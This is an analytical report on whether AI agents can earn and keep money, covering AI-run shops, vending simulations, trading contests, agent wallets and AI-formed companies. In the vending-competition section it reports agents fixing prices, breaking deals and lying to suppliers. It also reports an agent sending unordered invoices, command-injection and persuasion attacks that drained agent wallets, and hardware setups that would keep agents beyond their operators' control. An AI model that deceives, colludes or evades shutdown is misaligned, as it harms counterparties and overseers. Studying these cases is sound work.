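In August the shop manager Luna recommended dismissing an assistant who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Several newspapers treated the dismissal as a milestone, but according to Stan's account of the conversation logs, Luna had written an attendance policy and forgotten it. It issued warnings and arranged training for months, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable.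 Petersson thought that a human boss would have acted much sooner.

Felix, one of the shop assistants, told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist, though he also called Luna a decent manager. Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers. It also keeps asking him to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. He ignores some of its requests because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended.

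But he was not allowed to sell the SFGate reporter a drink. The reporter had to order it by phone from Luna, which misheard the brand name Olipop and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A human cashier would have been quicker, so using the agent at the till costs the business money even before it pays for computing.

This partly supports the view that agent-run businesses depend on human hands. People do the physical work, employ the staff, pay for the mistakes and step in when Luna forgets something. But Luna chose the candles, and people probably would have bought fewer. Because Andon Labs let the agent make bad decisions with real money, which few owners would do, the losses are better evidence of how well it can run a business.

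The owner may not need the shop to make money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in it except marketing for Andon Labs. The founders told the *Observer* that they were not trying to build a chain of AI-run shops (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). In September, though, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, its platform for handing a company over to agents. A loss of $40,000 is a modest price for that much press coverage, and the research may be worth it anyway, so the shop can stay open for years without being viable.

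### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its second street-level business, a café in Stockholm, on 18 April 2026. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, manages the café, which started with a little over $21,000. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for serving food and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, while human baristas made the coffee.

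Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, and attributes much of the spending to one-off setup costs. Some of the spending was wasteful. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits for a handful of employees, and tinned tomatoes, which no menu item used. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

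An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory. A language model can process only a certain amount of text at once, and when the record of an order drops out of that text, Mona can no longer take that order into account. Luna's forgotten attendance policy seems to have the same cause. Better record-keeping should help, as the inventory list did for Claudius, so this limit may well ease.

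The lack of customers will be harder to fix. Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) reports that 50 to 80 people came each day in the first two weeks, many of them curious about the AI. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

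That is a fall of at least 80%. Early customers spent roughly $5 to $8 each on average, so ten sales would bring in at most $80, which has to cover beans, rent and a barista. Fading novelty is probably only part of the cause, because the café is also hard to find. A human owner with an empty café would probably have gone outside to check the entrance. One early visitor walked past it twice before he noticed it. He emailed Mona about the sign but got no reply during his stay.

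### Vending-Bench

The same company's agents do far better in a simulation. The series grew out of a test called Vending-Bench, and the current version is harder than the first. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and bargaining with suppliers who may overcharge or deliver late. The score is the average of five runs.

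*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending spot. If it misses the fee for ten days, it goes bankrupt. It also pays for the text it writes. Its score is its bank balance at the end.

In July 2026 Andon Labs ran a competition between three strong models operating vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) calls the same sum a profit, but if each machine started with the usual $500, the profit was $10,682. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy for a single machine could make roughly $63,000 in a year, so the models could still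 do much better, though rivals on the same street would reduce what each could make.

The agents could email one another under pseudonyms, and they soon began to fix prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals, then sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, more than either competitor, and also lied to suppliers. An earlier Claude agent in the simulation had promised customers refunds it never paid.

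Anthropic blamed helpfulness training for the generosity of the shopkeeper agent that gave away tungsten. The agents in the simulation do not show that generosity, and the correction may have gone too far. Agreements between competitors on minimum prices are illegal in the United States even if nobody keeps them, and a real operator would be responsible for them.

Retail Systems writes that Opus 5 won "only by" lying and breaking deals, but the scores alone can't show that. To find out how much the dishonesty earned, Andon Labs would have to run the same models again under a rule against lying and compare the balances. The agents may also have behaved worse because they recognised that the street was imaginary. But earlier in 2026 an agent in Bottleneck Labs' test sent real people invoices for things they had not ordered, so that explanation isn't reliable.

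### Why simulated shops make more money

The simulation's fixed costs are low compared with a real shop's. A vending machine that pays a $2 daily fee and keeps $1 from each snack covers the fee with two sales a day. Andon Market's rent and wages come to about $517 a day. If it keeps $10 from an average sale, it needs 52 sales a day to cover them, not counting the cost of computing.

The number of simulated customers is also set by a formula, based on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. An agent that stocks the right goods at a sensible price will therefore sell them without having to make anyone aware of the machine. The agents with online shops failed because they couldn't find customers, and Mona seems to be failing for the same reason. Simulated customers also don't spend hours trying to talk the agent into giving away goods such as a PlayStation.

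Lying probably also has fewer consequences in a simulation. A real supplier who catches a customer lying can refuse the next order, tell other suppliers or go to court. A simulation could include some of these reactions, but it is hard to program a simulated supplier to hold a lie against a customer for as long as a real one might.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Opus 5 set the record in the simulation, while Andon Market, the shop on Union Street, runs on the weaker Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model would very likely buy fewer candles and remember its own rules, but it is much less clear that it would attract 52 paying customers a day to a shop that meets no particular need. A useful experiment would change only the model at Andon Market and keep everything else the same, including how much help people give.

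### Agents that haggle for their owners

Stronger models have shown a measurable advantage in one part of shopkeeping, bargaining over real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that agents then posted offers and haggled for the employees on Slack for a week, and nobody could step in once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard identical to one its buyer already had.

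Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one version counted. In two of the versions, a coin toss decided whether an employee's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or on the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

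Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference. The employees with the weaker agent didn't notice that they had done worse, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

None of the agents earned anything for itself. They spent a budget from Anthropic in a market made up of willing employees of the company. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service. If the agents had charged a 10% commission, they would have shared about $400, or less than $6 each.

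Dealing might be a more promising way for an agent to raise capital than selling candles. An agent that bought from weaker agents and resold to them might gain about $5 on a $20 item, and the weaker agents might never realise. This fits the easy-money view, but it would work only while the dealer had the better model. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus.

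## Trading accounts: whether agents can make capital grow

A trader doesn't need to find customers, which most of the shops failed to do. On a busy exchange, somebody will buy or sell at close to the current price at any hour, so an agent with money can start trading within seconds. But the people it trades against, whether directly or through their programs, also want to make money, and many of them trade for a living.

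### Six models with $10,000 each

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a program prompted each model every two or three minutes. The prompt contained recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies and the state of the model's account, but no news or history of its earlier decisions. The model replied with an order or chose to hold.

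The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader can go long, to gain if the price rises, or short, to gain if it falls. Trades use leverage, meaning the trader deposits only part of the contract's value, in this contest as little as a twentieth, so gains and losses are large compared with the deposit.

One of Claude's trades shows the effect. On 19 October Claude had $10,259 in its account and went long on 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each, a position of $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. It held the position for 16 hours, through 443 prompts, until bitcoin reached $111,000. A price rise of less than 3% had earned it about $1,840, or 18% of the account. A fall of 1.5% would have cost it 10% of the account.

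The final returns and balances below, and the trade counts for Claude and Gemini, come from Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The trade counts for the two winners come from Liana's *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (2025).

| Model | Return | Final balance | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% | $12,232 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | $10,489 | 41 |
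| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | $6,919 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | $5,469 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | $4,329 | 238 |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | $3,733 | – |

(ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gives different balances for the four losers, such as $5,799 for Claude, perhaps because it recorded them at a different moment.)

The average account lost 28%. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) notes that the season had no bitcoin benchmark, but bitcoin fell by far less than 28% in those 17 days, so holding it would have beaten the average model. Holding cash would have beaten four of the six models.

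It is hard to tell what separated the winners from the losers. Liana credits Qwen's discipline and says it made the fewest trades, but Claude made fewer and lost almost a third of its money. Fees don't explain the ranking either. Qwen paid the most, $1,654, because its positions were large. Gemini paid $1,331 and would still have lost about $4,340 without fees. All six models made money on only 25–30% of their trades. DeepSeek and Claude both went long nearly all the time, yet they finished 36 percentage points apart.

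That leaves the size and timing of a few large bets. On 27 October, nine days into the contest, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but they lost most of the gains within a week. If Nof1 had stopped the contest on the 27th, the headlines would have been about those gains.

### Season 1.5 and the contests that followed

Nof1 ran a second contest, called Season 1.5, from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology stocks. Each model entered four versions of the contest, with $10,000 in each. One version had no extra rules, one forced the models to cut losses early, one showed them their rivals' results, and one relaxed the limits on leverage.

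The accounts together lost about a third of their $320,000, and only 6 of the 32 finished in profit, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. The stocks themselves did not fall nearly that much, so holding them would again have been better.

xAI's Grok 4.20 made four of the six profits. Aigazine lists its returns as 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48%. If each account had an independent 6-in-32 chance of a profit, the chance that at least one of the eight models would profit in all four contests would be about 1%. Grok's results are the best sign of skill in either season, but its four accounts were not independent. The same model traded the same stocks in the same two weeks, so one good bet could have raised all four returns.

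These results also give some support to the view that the limits are moving. ForkLog reports that GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third, so newer versions of three models that had lost heavily in October took the top three places. Four of the eight entrants were new, so a random ranking would have put new entrants in all three places 7% of the time. Qwen, which won the first season, made 43 trades in that season and 1,418 in one version of the second, where Grok 4.20 made 158.

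By late November 2026 Nof1 had still not started its next season. Sina reports that the company plans to use it mainly to test its own models. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software around them. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since Nof1 intends to sell such software, but other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two.

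*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four agent designs on live stock and cryptocurrency markets and found that an agent's software design accounted for more of the variation in results than its underlying model did.

### Thousands of agents on one model

Eight models are a small sample. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger one in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, drawn from two systems they operated themselves. They report losses in both, which a company has little reason to exaggerate.

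In the first system, users put their own cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts. A Qwen-based agent managed each account and traded 12 memecoins for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account ended with 49% of its stake, and 16% of accounts made a profit. Every trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that moved its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it even if prices hadn't changed. Users still withdrew 92% of the money they deposited in total, so the larger accounts presumably did better or traded less.

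The second system ran from June 2026 on Hyperliquid, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. In one week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the traders were in profit. The traders came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. Over seven weeks the agents lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees.

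The agents were particularly bad at selling. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point in the first day, but half of those closed at a loss. A mechanical rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the result by 0.39% per position, though not enough to make the agents profitable. Their median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets.

Users caused much of this, which fits the human-hands view. The risk level each user set on a slider strongly affected the agent's leverage, and many liquidations (forced closures by the exchange) came from one combination of settings.

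A comparison of models is less favourable to the moving-limits view than the Season 1.5 ranking. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations to three models, including Fable 5, the best performer on the Remote Labor Index. They found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions, although Fable 5 cost $204 to run and a Qwen model cost $8. Adding far more information to the prompt did not help either. The replay covered only short-term trades, so a stronger model might still have an advantage in slower investments that reward research.

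### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a trader's weekly returns have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, which measures how widely they vary. After *n* weeks, the standard error of the average, roughly the amount by which luck is likely to distort it, is

standard error = s / √n

A common rule is to believe in a trader's skill only if the average return is at least two standard errors above zero. That requires

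n ≥ (2s / m)²

The six returns in Alpha Arena's first season had a standard deviation of 34.5 percentage points over 17 days. The spread produced by luck grows with the square root of time, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 22 points over one week. The estimate is rough, but the winners' accounts moved by more than 22 points in the last week.

| True average return per week | Weeks needed | Typical growth per week if the trader reinvests everything |
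|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,936 (37 years) | −1.4% |
| 2% | 484 (9 years) | −0.4% |
| 5% | 78 (a year and a half) | +2.6% |

The season lasted two and a half weeks. Even after trading for the times listed in the table, a trader with exactly that much skill would have only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck can also make a good trader look worse.

The last column shows a separate problem with such large bets. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero but has shrunk by a quarter. The typical growth rate is therefore lower than the average return by about s²/2, which is 2.4% a week here. A trader with a real advantage of 2% a week would slowly lose its money at these stakes. At half the stakes, it would earn 1% a week on average, lose 0.6% to this effect, and grow.

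Leverage multiplies *m* and *s* by the same factor, so it does not change the number of weeks needed to detect skill. Nof1 argued that leverage speeds up feedback, which is true only in the sense that gains and losses arrive sooner.

Luck alone could explain Qwen's win. If six equally bad traders each had an expected loss of 28%, and their results varied by chance as much as the contest results did, the best of them would on average gain about 16%, not far from Qwen's 22%. This reasoning is partly circular because Qwen's own result went into the estimates, but the final ranking is still not strong evidence that any model was better than another.

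Running more accounts can partly make up for a short trading period. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that a model can make drastically different trades when researchers repeat the same run, so one account per model is unreliable. Barton and colleagues started identical agents 15 minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second gained $21. But accounts that trade on the same day share the market's ups and downs. When Barton and colleagues treated each position as a separate piece of evidence, their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow.

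The evidence that typical agents lose money is much stronger than the evidence that any particular agent can make it, because the losses recur across thousands of accounts, several markets and different months.

Prediction markets could give a quicker answer. Traders there buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing otherwise. To profit on average, a trader has to be more accurate than the price. In a test that Business Standard describes, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time. If it were equally accurate on contracts that cost 60 cents, it would gain an average of 8 cents on each, but at 70 cents it would lose 2. At 60 cents, about 136 unrelated bets would be enough to pass the two-standard-error test. An agent could place them in a few weeks if it found enough independent events,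 since many bets on the same election would count as little more than one.

### Why profits shrink as the stakes grow

None of these agents had enough money to move a large market. A successful one eventually would, just as a large seller moves the price of a small token. Suppose the agent finds a coin that is too cheap by a fraction *e*, and each extra dollar it trades worsens its average price by a fraction *k*. If it trades *s* dollars (here an amount, not a standard deviation), its profit is

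s × (e − k × s)

This is highest when s = e/(2k), where the profit is e²/(4k).

If the coin is 1% too cheap and every $100,000 traded worsens the price by 0.1 percentage points, a $10,000 trade earns $99. The most profitable trade, $500,000, earns $2,500, so 50 times the money earns only about 25 times the profit. A trade of $1 million earns nothing.

Rivals using the same model reduce the profit further, since they are likely to notice the same underpriced coin. If ten agents each take the other nine into account when deciding how much to trade, they earn about $83 each, or $826 in total. If each trades $500,000 as though it were alone, together they push the price up by 5% to exploit a 1% pricing error, and each loses $20,000.

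In practice, agents running on the same model crowd into the same trades. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in the memecoin system bought the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues also found that the agents' holdings became more alike over the three weeks.

Anyone whose agent trades well therefore has a reason to hide it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting advantage, but that the public won't hear about the first ones that do. Public contests would be a poor place to look for them. Agents' failures in these contests are good evidence about ordinary models with simple software, but much weaker evidence about a private agent with a trading firm's data and fast connections.

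A much more capable trader could find more pricing errors and judge their size better. But in perpetual futures one trader's gain is another's loss, so its profits would depend on how much others were willing to lose. If each opportunity like the cheap coin earned $2,500, the trader would need 40,000 of them to earn the $100 million assumed earlier as the cost of training a frontier model.

The agent could earn more in a deeper market, such as one for a major currency, where a trade of the same size moves the price much less. If the market is a thousand times deeper than the coin's, a 0.1% error is worth $25,000, ten times as much as the 1% error in the coin. But to earn that, the agent would have to take a $50 million position and recognise a much smaller error before professional firms do. An agent with $10,000 is therefore better suited to small markets until it has more money or credit.

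## Keys, accounts and law: whether agents can keep and spend what they get

The companies and users who funded the trading agents kept control of the accounts. If one of the agents had turned its $10,000 into $1 million, its owner could have withdrawn the money the same day. An agent can keep money only if it has some power over it that people cannot simply revoke. That power depends on who can sign a payment, though the law may treat someone other than the signer as the owner.

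### Four ways to hold an agent's money

Developers can set up an agent's cryptocurrency wallet in several ways. The table lists them in order, from the least agent control to the most.

| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can block a payment | Who can switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the key | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| The agent spends within limits | The agent, up to the limit, and the operator | The operator, by lowering the limit or emptying the wallet | The operator |
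| Several parties must approve | Any group with enough keys | Any group whose refusal leaves too few keys | The operator |
| The key sits in protected hardware | Only the agent's program | Nobody, unless the currency has an issuer who can freeze it | Whoever runs the hardware |

All this concerns what Allen and colleagues call execution autonomy, an agent's ability to keep running against other people's wishes. It has little to do with intelligence autonomy, the ability to decide for itself. An agent may choose every purchase even though its operator holds the key, if the operator approves whatever it proposes. Nobody can overrule an agent in protected hardware, even if it chooses badly.

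**The operator holds the key.** The agent can only request a payment, and a person must sign it. Truth Terminal's wallet worked this way in October 2024, when Ayrey managed it. The protection depends on how carefully the person reads the requests. An operator who spends five seconds on each of 200 daily requests will approve them all in about 17 minutes without properly checking any.

**The agent spends within limits.** Here the agent can sign payments, but the wallet's software rejects any that exceed a cap. If the cap is *c* dollars a day and the operator takes *t* days to notice a problem, the most the agent can lose is

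c × t

An agent with a cap of $100 a day can spend at most $700 between weekly checks. A cap on each payment is much weaker if the agent can make any number of payments. Allen and colleagues therefore also suggest limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when it spends unusually fast. They want these controls in place beforehand because a blockchain payment is final and a bad reputation comes too late to prevent the first loss.

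**Several parties must approve.** A multi-signature wallet has *n* keys and pays only if at least *m* of them sign. An agent with *k* of the keys

- can spend without anyone's help if k ≥ m, and
- can block everyone else if k > n − m.

In a wallet that needs two of three keys, an agent with one key cannot spend alone, and it cannot block a payment that the other two keyholders sign. In a wallet that has two keys and needs both, an agent with one key still cannot spend alone, but it can block every payment. That could give the operator a reason to keep the agent running, because if the operator deletes the agent and has no copy of its key, nobody can ever spend the money.

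Shared approval also protects against theft. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting each key, independently of the others, the chance of the wallet being emptied falls from 5% with a single key to about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³) when two of three keys are needed.

**The key sits in protected hardware.** Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if the owner orders it to. This area can keep a key hidden from the operator.

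1. The agent's program starts inside the sealed area and generates a private key there.
2. The chip signs a certificate with a fingerprint of the program that is running.
3. Outsiders compare the fingerprint with the published code, and check that the code contains no command to reveal the key or let the operator sign.
4. From then on, only that program can sign payments from the wallet.

The operator can still turn the machine off, which would make the money inaccessible if no other machine had the key. Developers can avoid depending on one machine by using a network of them. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS and Oasis, a blockchain network built on such hardware, that lets developers run agents this way.

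Allen and colleagues list several weaknesses. Users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the chip's own secrets, and attackers may find flaws in the hardware. The machine's host can also interrupt the program and restart it from an earlier saved state. For example, if an agent pays a supplier at noon and the host restarts it from its 11 a.m. state, it may pay again. Keeping a record on other machines can prevent this, but developers often integrate such protection badly, and doing it properly may slow the system considerably.

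Most agents also depend on a language model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can close the agent's account however well the agent's key is protected.

An agent with sole control of its key can still lose the use of its stablecoins, because Circle and Tether, which issue the two best-known dollar stablecoins, freeze tokens when authorities ask them to enforce sanctions. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but a fall in its price might leave the agent unable to pay its bills.

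Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents", and they list how to detect and stop them as an open research question. Besides protected hardware, such an agent would need to move to new machines whenever somebody turned off the old ones.

### Freysa, aixbt and Lobstar Wilde

An agent that can spend freely can also lose money freely, and three cases show different ways of doing so.

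Freysa was an agent in a game where players tried to persuade it to hand over the prize fund it guarded. In November 2024 one player won the fund this way. An instruction to a model can fail because the model misreads it or because someone talks the model out of following it, as happened with the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine after about 140 messages. A spending limit in the wallet would still block large payments even if the model tried to make them.

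In March 2025, an attacker stole $100,000 from aixbt, the agent that sold investment ideas. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, meaning the attacker got the agent to carry out commands that did not come from its operator. The attacker did not need to steal the private key, because aixbt signed the payment itself. Protected hardware would not have helped much if the program inside it had accepted the same command. A spending cap of $100 a day would have helped, because the attacker would have needed 1,000 days to take the same amount.

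Allen and colleagues report a related weakness in agents built with ElizaOS's software, where small changes to stored memory can lead an agent to make unauthorised payments.

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth $450,000 on paper instead of a $100 tip. The loss was larger than aixbt's, and no attacker was involved. The agent could only ask for the tokens back. The stranger may have got much less than $450,000 for them.

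These losses weaken the easy-money view in one respect. An agent with a 10% chance each month of giving away its whole balance has only a 28% chance of still having it after a year. Sole control of a wallet would therefore have drawbacks as well as benefits for today's agents, which would probably end up richer if a careful operator held a second key. Better models should be more reliable, though, and spending limits are already easy to set.

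### Wallets for agents, and shops that turn them away

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a post on the personal blog rentierdigital.xyz, describes the product as a way for agents to operate outside the banking system. The post also reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in March that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they fail identity checks. Armstrong had a commercial interest in saying so, since Coinbase sells an alternative, but identity checks are a real obstacle for agents.

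Banks can also serve agents by checking the identities of the people behind them. The same post mentions Meow, which launched banking for agents in April 2026 and handles account opening, identity checks, cards and transfers. An agent can do much of the paperwork for such an account, but somebody else has to be the customer.

Visa's agent wallet, Visa CLI, explicitly ties an agent to a person. *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version that Visa announced on 22 November. The owner enters the details of a personal Visa card and confirms a one-time code with the bank. Visa then adds the agent's public key to a directory. Anyone can use this key to check a signature made with the agent's matching private key, so a business can confirm that a request came from a registered agent.

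The agent can then look for paid work on marketplaces such as Taskmarket, where agents post jobs and complete them for one another. Visa's examples of these jobs include 15-second video advertisements, music and paid surveys. Clients pay in a dollar stablecoin, which the agent can spend on online services up to a limit. Only the owner can add money or withdraw it.

When an agent "earns" through Visa CLI, the owner gets paid. Visa also presents it this way. The head of its cryptocurrency unit said that ordinary people should be able to earn income from work that software does for them.

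One account can have up to 25 agents, each with its own limit. If an owner gives 25 agents $200 each, the account could lose $5,000 before anyone steps in. Access is by invitation and only for cardholders in the United States, and it is too early to know whether the agents will earn a meaningful amount. Visa's card check links an agent to an identifiable person, but Visa says it does not amount to the identity check that banks must carry out. The check also doesn't assess the quality of the agent's work.

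Other companies block agents. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel and shop online. Daodu (2026) reports in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* that Amazon blocked it two weeks later. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the agent and that Muse did not identify itself as an AI while browsing. Meta replied that Muse had no access to passwords or payment methods and that users had to approve every transaction.

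Both companies could be right about the facts. A user may well have approved the purchase, but Amazon cannot see that, and it may face a complaint if the user later denies having done so. Amazon also has a commercial reason to want people to look at its pages.

JPMorgan Chase bars outside agents from its customers' accounts. According to Daodu, the bank does this because it is difficult to verify whom an agent represents and unclear who would be liable. Proof, a Boston company, hopes to change such policies with a protocol called x401. A website could use it to require evidence that an agent acts for a particular person whose identity has been verified against a government document and a biometric signature.

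Agents with a known owner now have more ways to pay and be paid than they had in 2024. But the new systems could make things harder for agents without a known owner, because shops that used to wonder whether a visitor was human can now ask for proof of who is responsible for it.

### Who owns an agent's wallet

An AI cannot own property under current law, so a person, company or trust has to own the property. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that agents cannot enter binding agreements without a legal sponsor. Placing an agent inside a shell company or trust does not solve this, because the arrangement still depends on human directors or beneficiaries. The Truth Collective, the foundation that holds Truth Terminal's assets, is one such arrangement.

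The lawyer Schmidt takes nearly the opposite view in *When AI Agents Become Crypto Millionaires*. He writes that cryptocurrency lets agents operate as "fully autonomous economic entities" that hold assets with no bank account or human oversight. His main example is Andreessen's bitcoin, which he says went to an AI, not a human. But a person set up the wallet, and Andreessen regarded the transfer as a payment to Ayrey. Schmidt's argument is stronger as a claim about technology, since a program can create a key and receive money without anyone's permission.

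Legal ownership matters even when the agent signs the payments. If a thief empties the wallet, only the owner can go to court. If the owner goes bankrupt, creditors will probably claim the wallet along with the owner's other assets. The tax authorities will also want to know whose income it was, which is one reason Ayrey needed lawyers.

Protected hardware could completely separate ownership of money from control over it. If an operator died and left an agent running with $1 million that only its program could spend, a court could award the money to the operator's heirs but have no way to move it. The order would help the heirs only if the agent used an exchange, a stablecoin or a host that a court could reach.

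Guidance issued in 2013 by FinCEN, the US Treasury office that fights financial crime, treats companies that exchange or issue virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. Most checks therefore happen when people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. This is a problem for regulators because an agent that pays other agents directly from its own wallet may never go through those checks.

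Allen and colleagues ask who would count as the operator of such an agent. In 2019 FinCEN extended its rules to mixers, services that make payments harder to trace. American prosecutors later relied on this in a case over the mixer Tornado Cash, arguing that maintaining the service amounted to running a business, whoever had first written the code. By the same reasoning, authorities could easily hold a person responsible for an agent if that person paid its bills and repaired its software. It is less clear whom they could pursue if the agent paid its own bills and nobody maintained it.

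### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026, an agent called Manfred reportedly formed its own limited liability company in Ohio, Aineko LLC. The owners of such a company do not normally have to pay its debts themselves. Manfred's developer, Justice Conder, runs ClawBank, a service that forms companies and opens accounts for AI agents.

BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain services provider, reports that Manfred applied for and received a federal tax number, opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. The post also says that no human signed the founding documents.

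The equally enthusiastic account on rentierdigital.xyz says, however, that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor and would be responsible if it broke a contract or harmed somebody. Both accounts can be true only if his guarantee was separate from the founding documents. Neither blog is a strong source, and the company's filing with the state would be better evidence of whose name is on it.

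Conder's own claim is narrower and concerns who did the paperwork. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes him as saying that, "to the company's knowledge", no agent had previously started and completed the formation of its own corporation. He also had a good reason to publicise the incorporation, because he was selling the service that Manfred used.

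The tax number shows little about whether a person was involved. The Internal Revenue Service issues such numbers automatically and requires a private company to name an individual as the responsible party. American banks must also identify a person who controls a company before opening its account. Unless the usual rules were broken, both the number and the account were tied to a real person's identity, even if Manfred completed the applications itself.

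If the blog is right, Conder took on more risk than most company founders do, while Manfred took on none. A member of an LLC is usually not liable for its debts, but a guarantor gives up that protection.

Manfred's company is therefore weak evidence that an AI can own things, but better evidence that agents can do the work of forming a company, with a person contributing little more than a name. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs hold property through human allies. An ally who only has to lend a name is easier to find than one who has to fill in forms, deal with a bank and run the business. But the ally would still be legally responsible, which should deter anyone who considers it carefully.

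### Companies without human members

Some legal scholars think an AI could operate without a human owner under existing law. In the 2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to do this with an ordinary LLC.

1. A person forms the company and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts internal rules that bind the company to follow a particular program's decisions.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
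4. The person resigns. The company and its rules remain, but it no longer has any members.

The program would direct an entity that is a legal person and can own property, sign contracts and appear in court, though the program itself would still not be a legal person.

Critics doubt that the last step works. Under the model statute that many American states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Supporters reply that a company's own rules can override this provision in some states. But those rules are an agreement among members, and it is unclear whether the agreement still applies once every member has left. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has written against Bayern's reading of the statutes and doubts that they allow such a result. The law professor Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously and considered it dangerous, because companies of this kind would be useful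 to criminals.

*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a 2023 paper in *Science* which argued that nothing in the law of several American states clearly prevents an AI from running a company. John Nay, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, heads the company Norm Ai. In July 2026 he and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, proposed a new kind of business called an artificial intelligence company. An AI agent would run its daily affairs, and the company could own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued.

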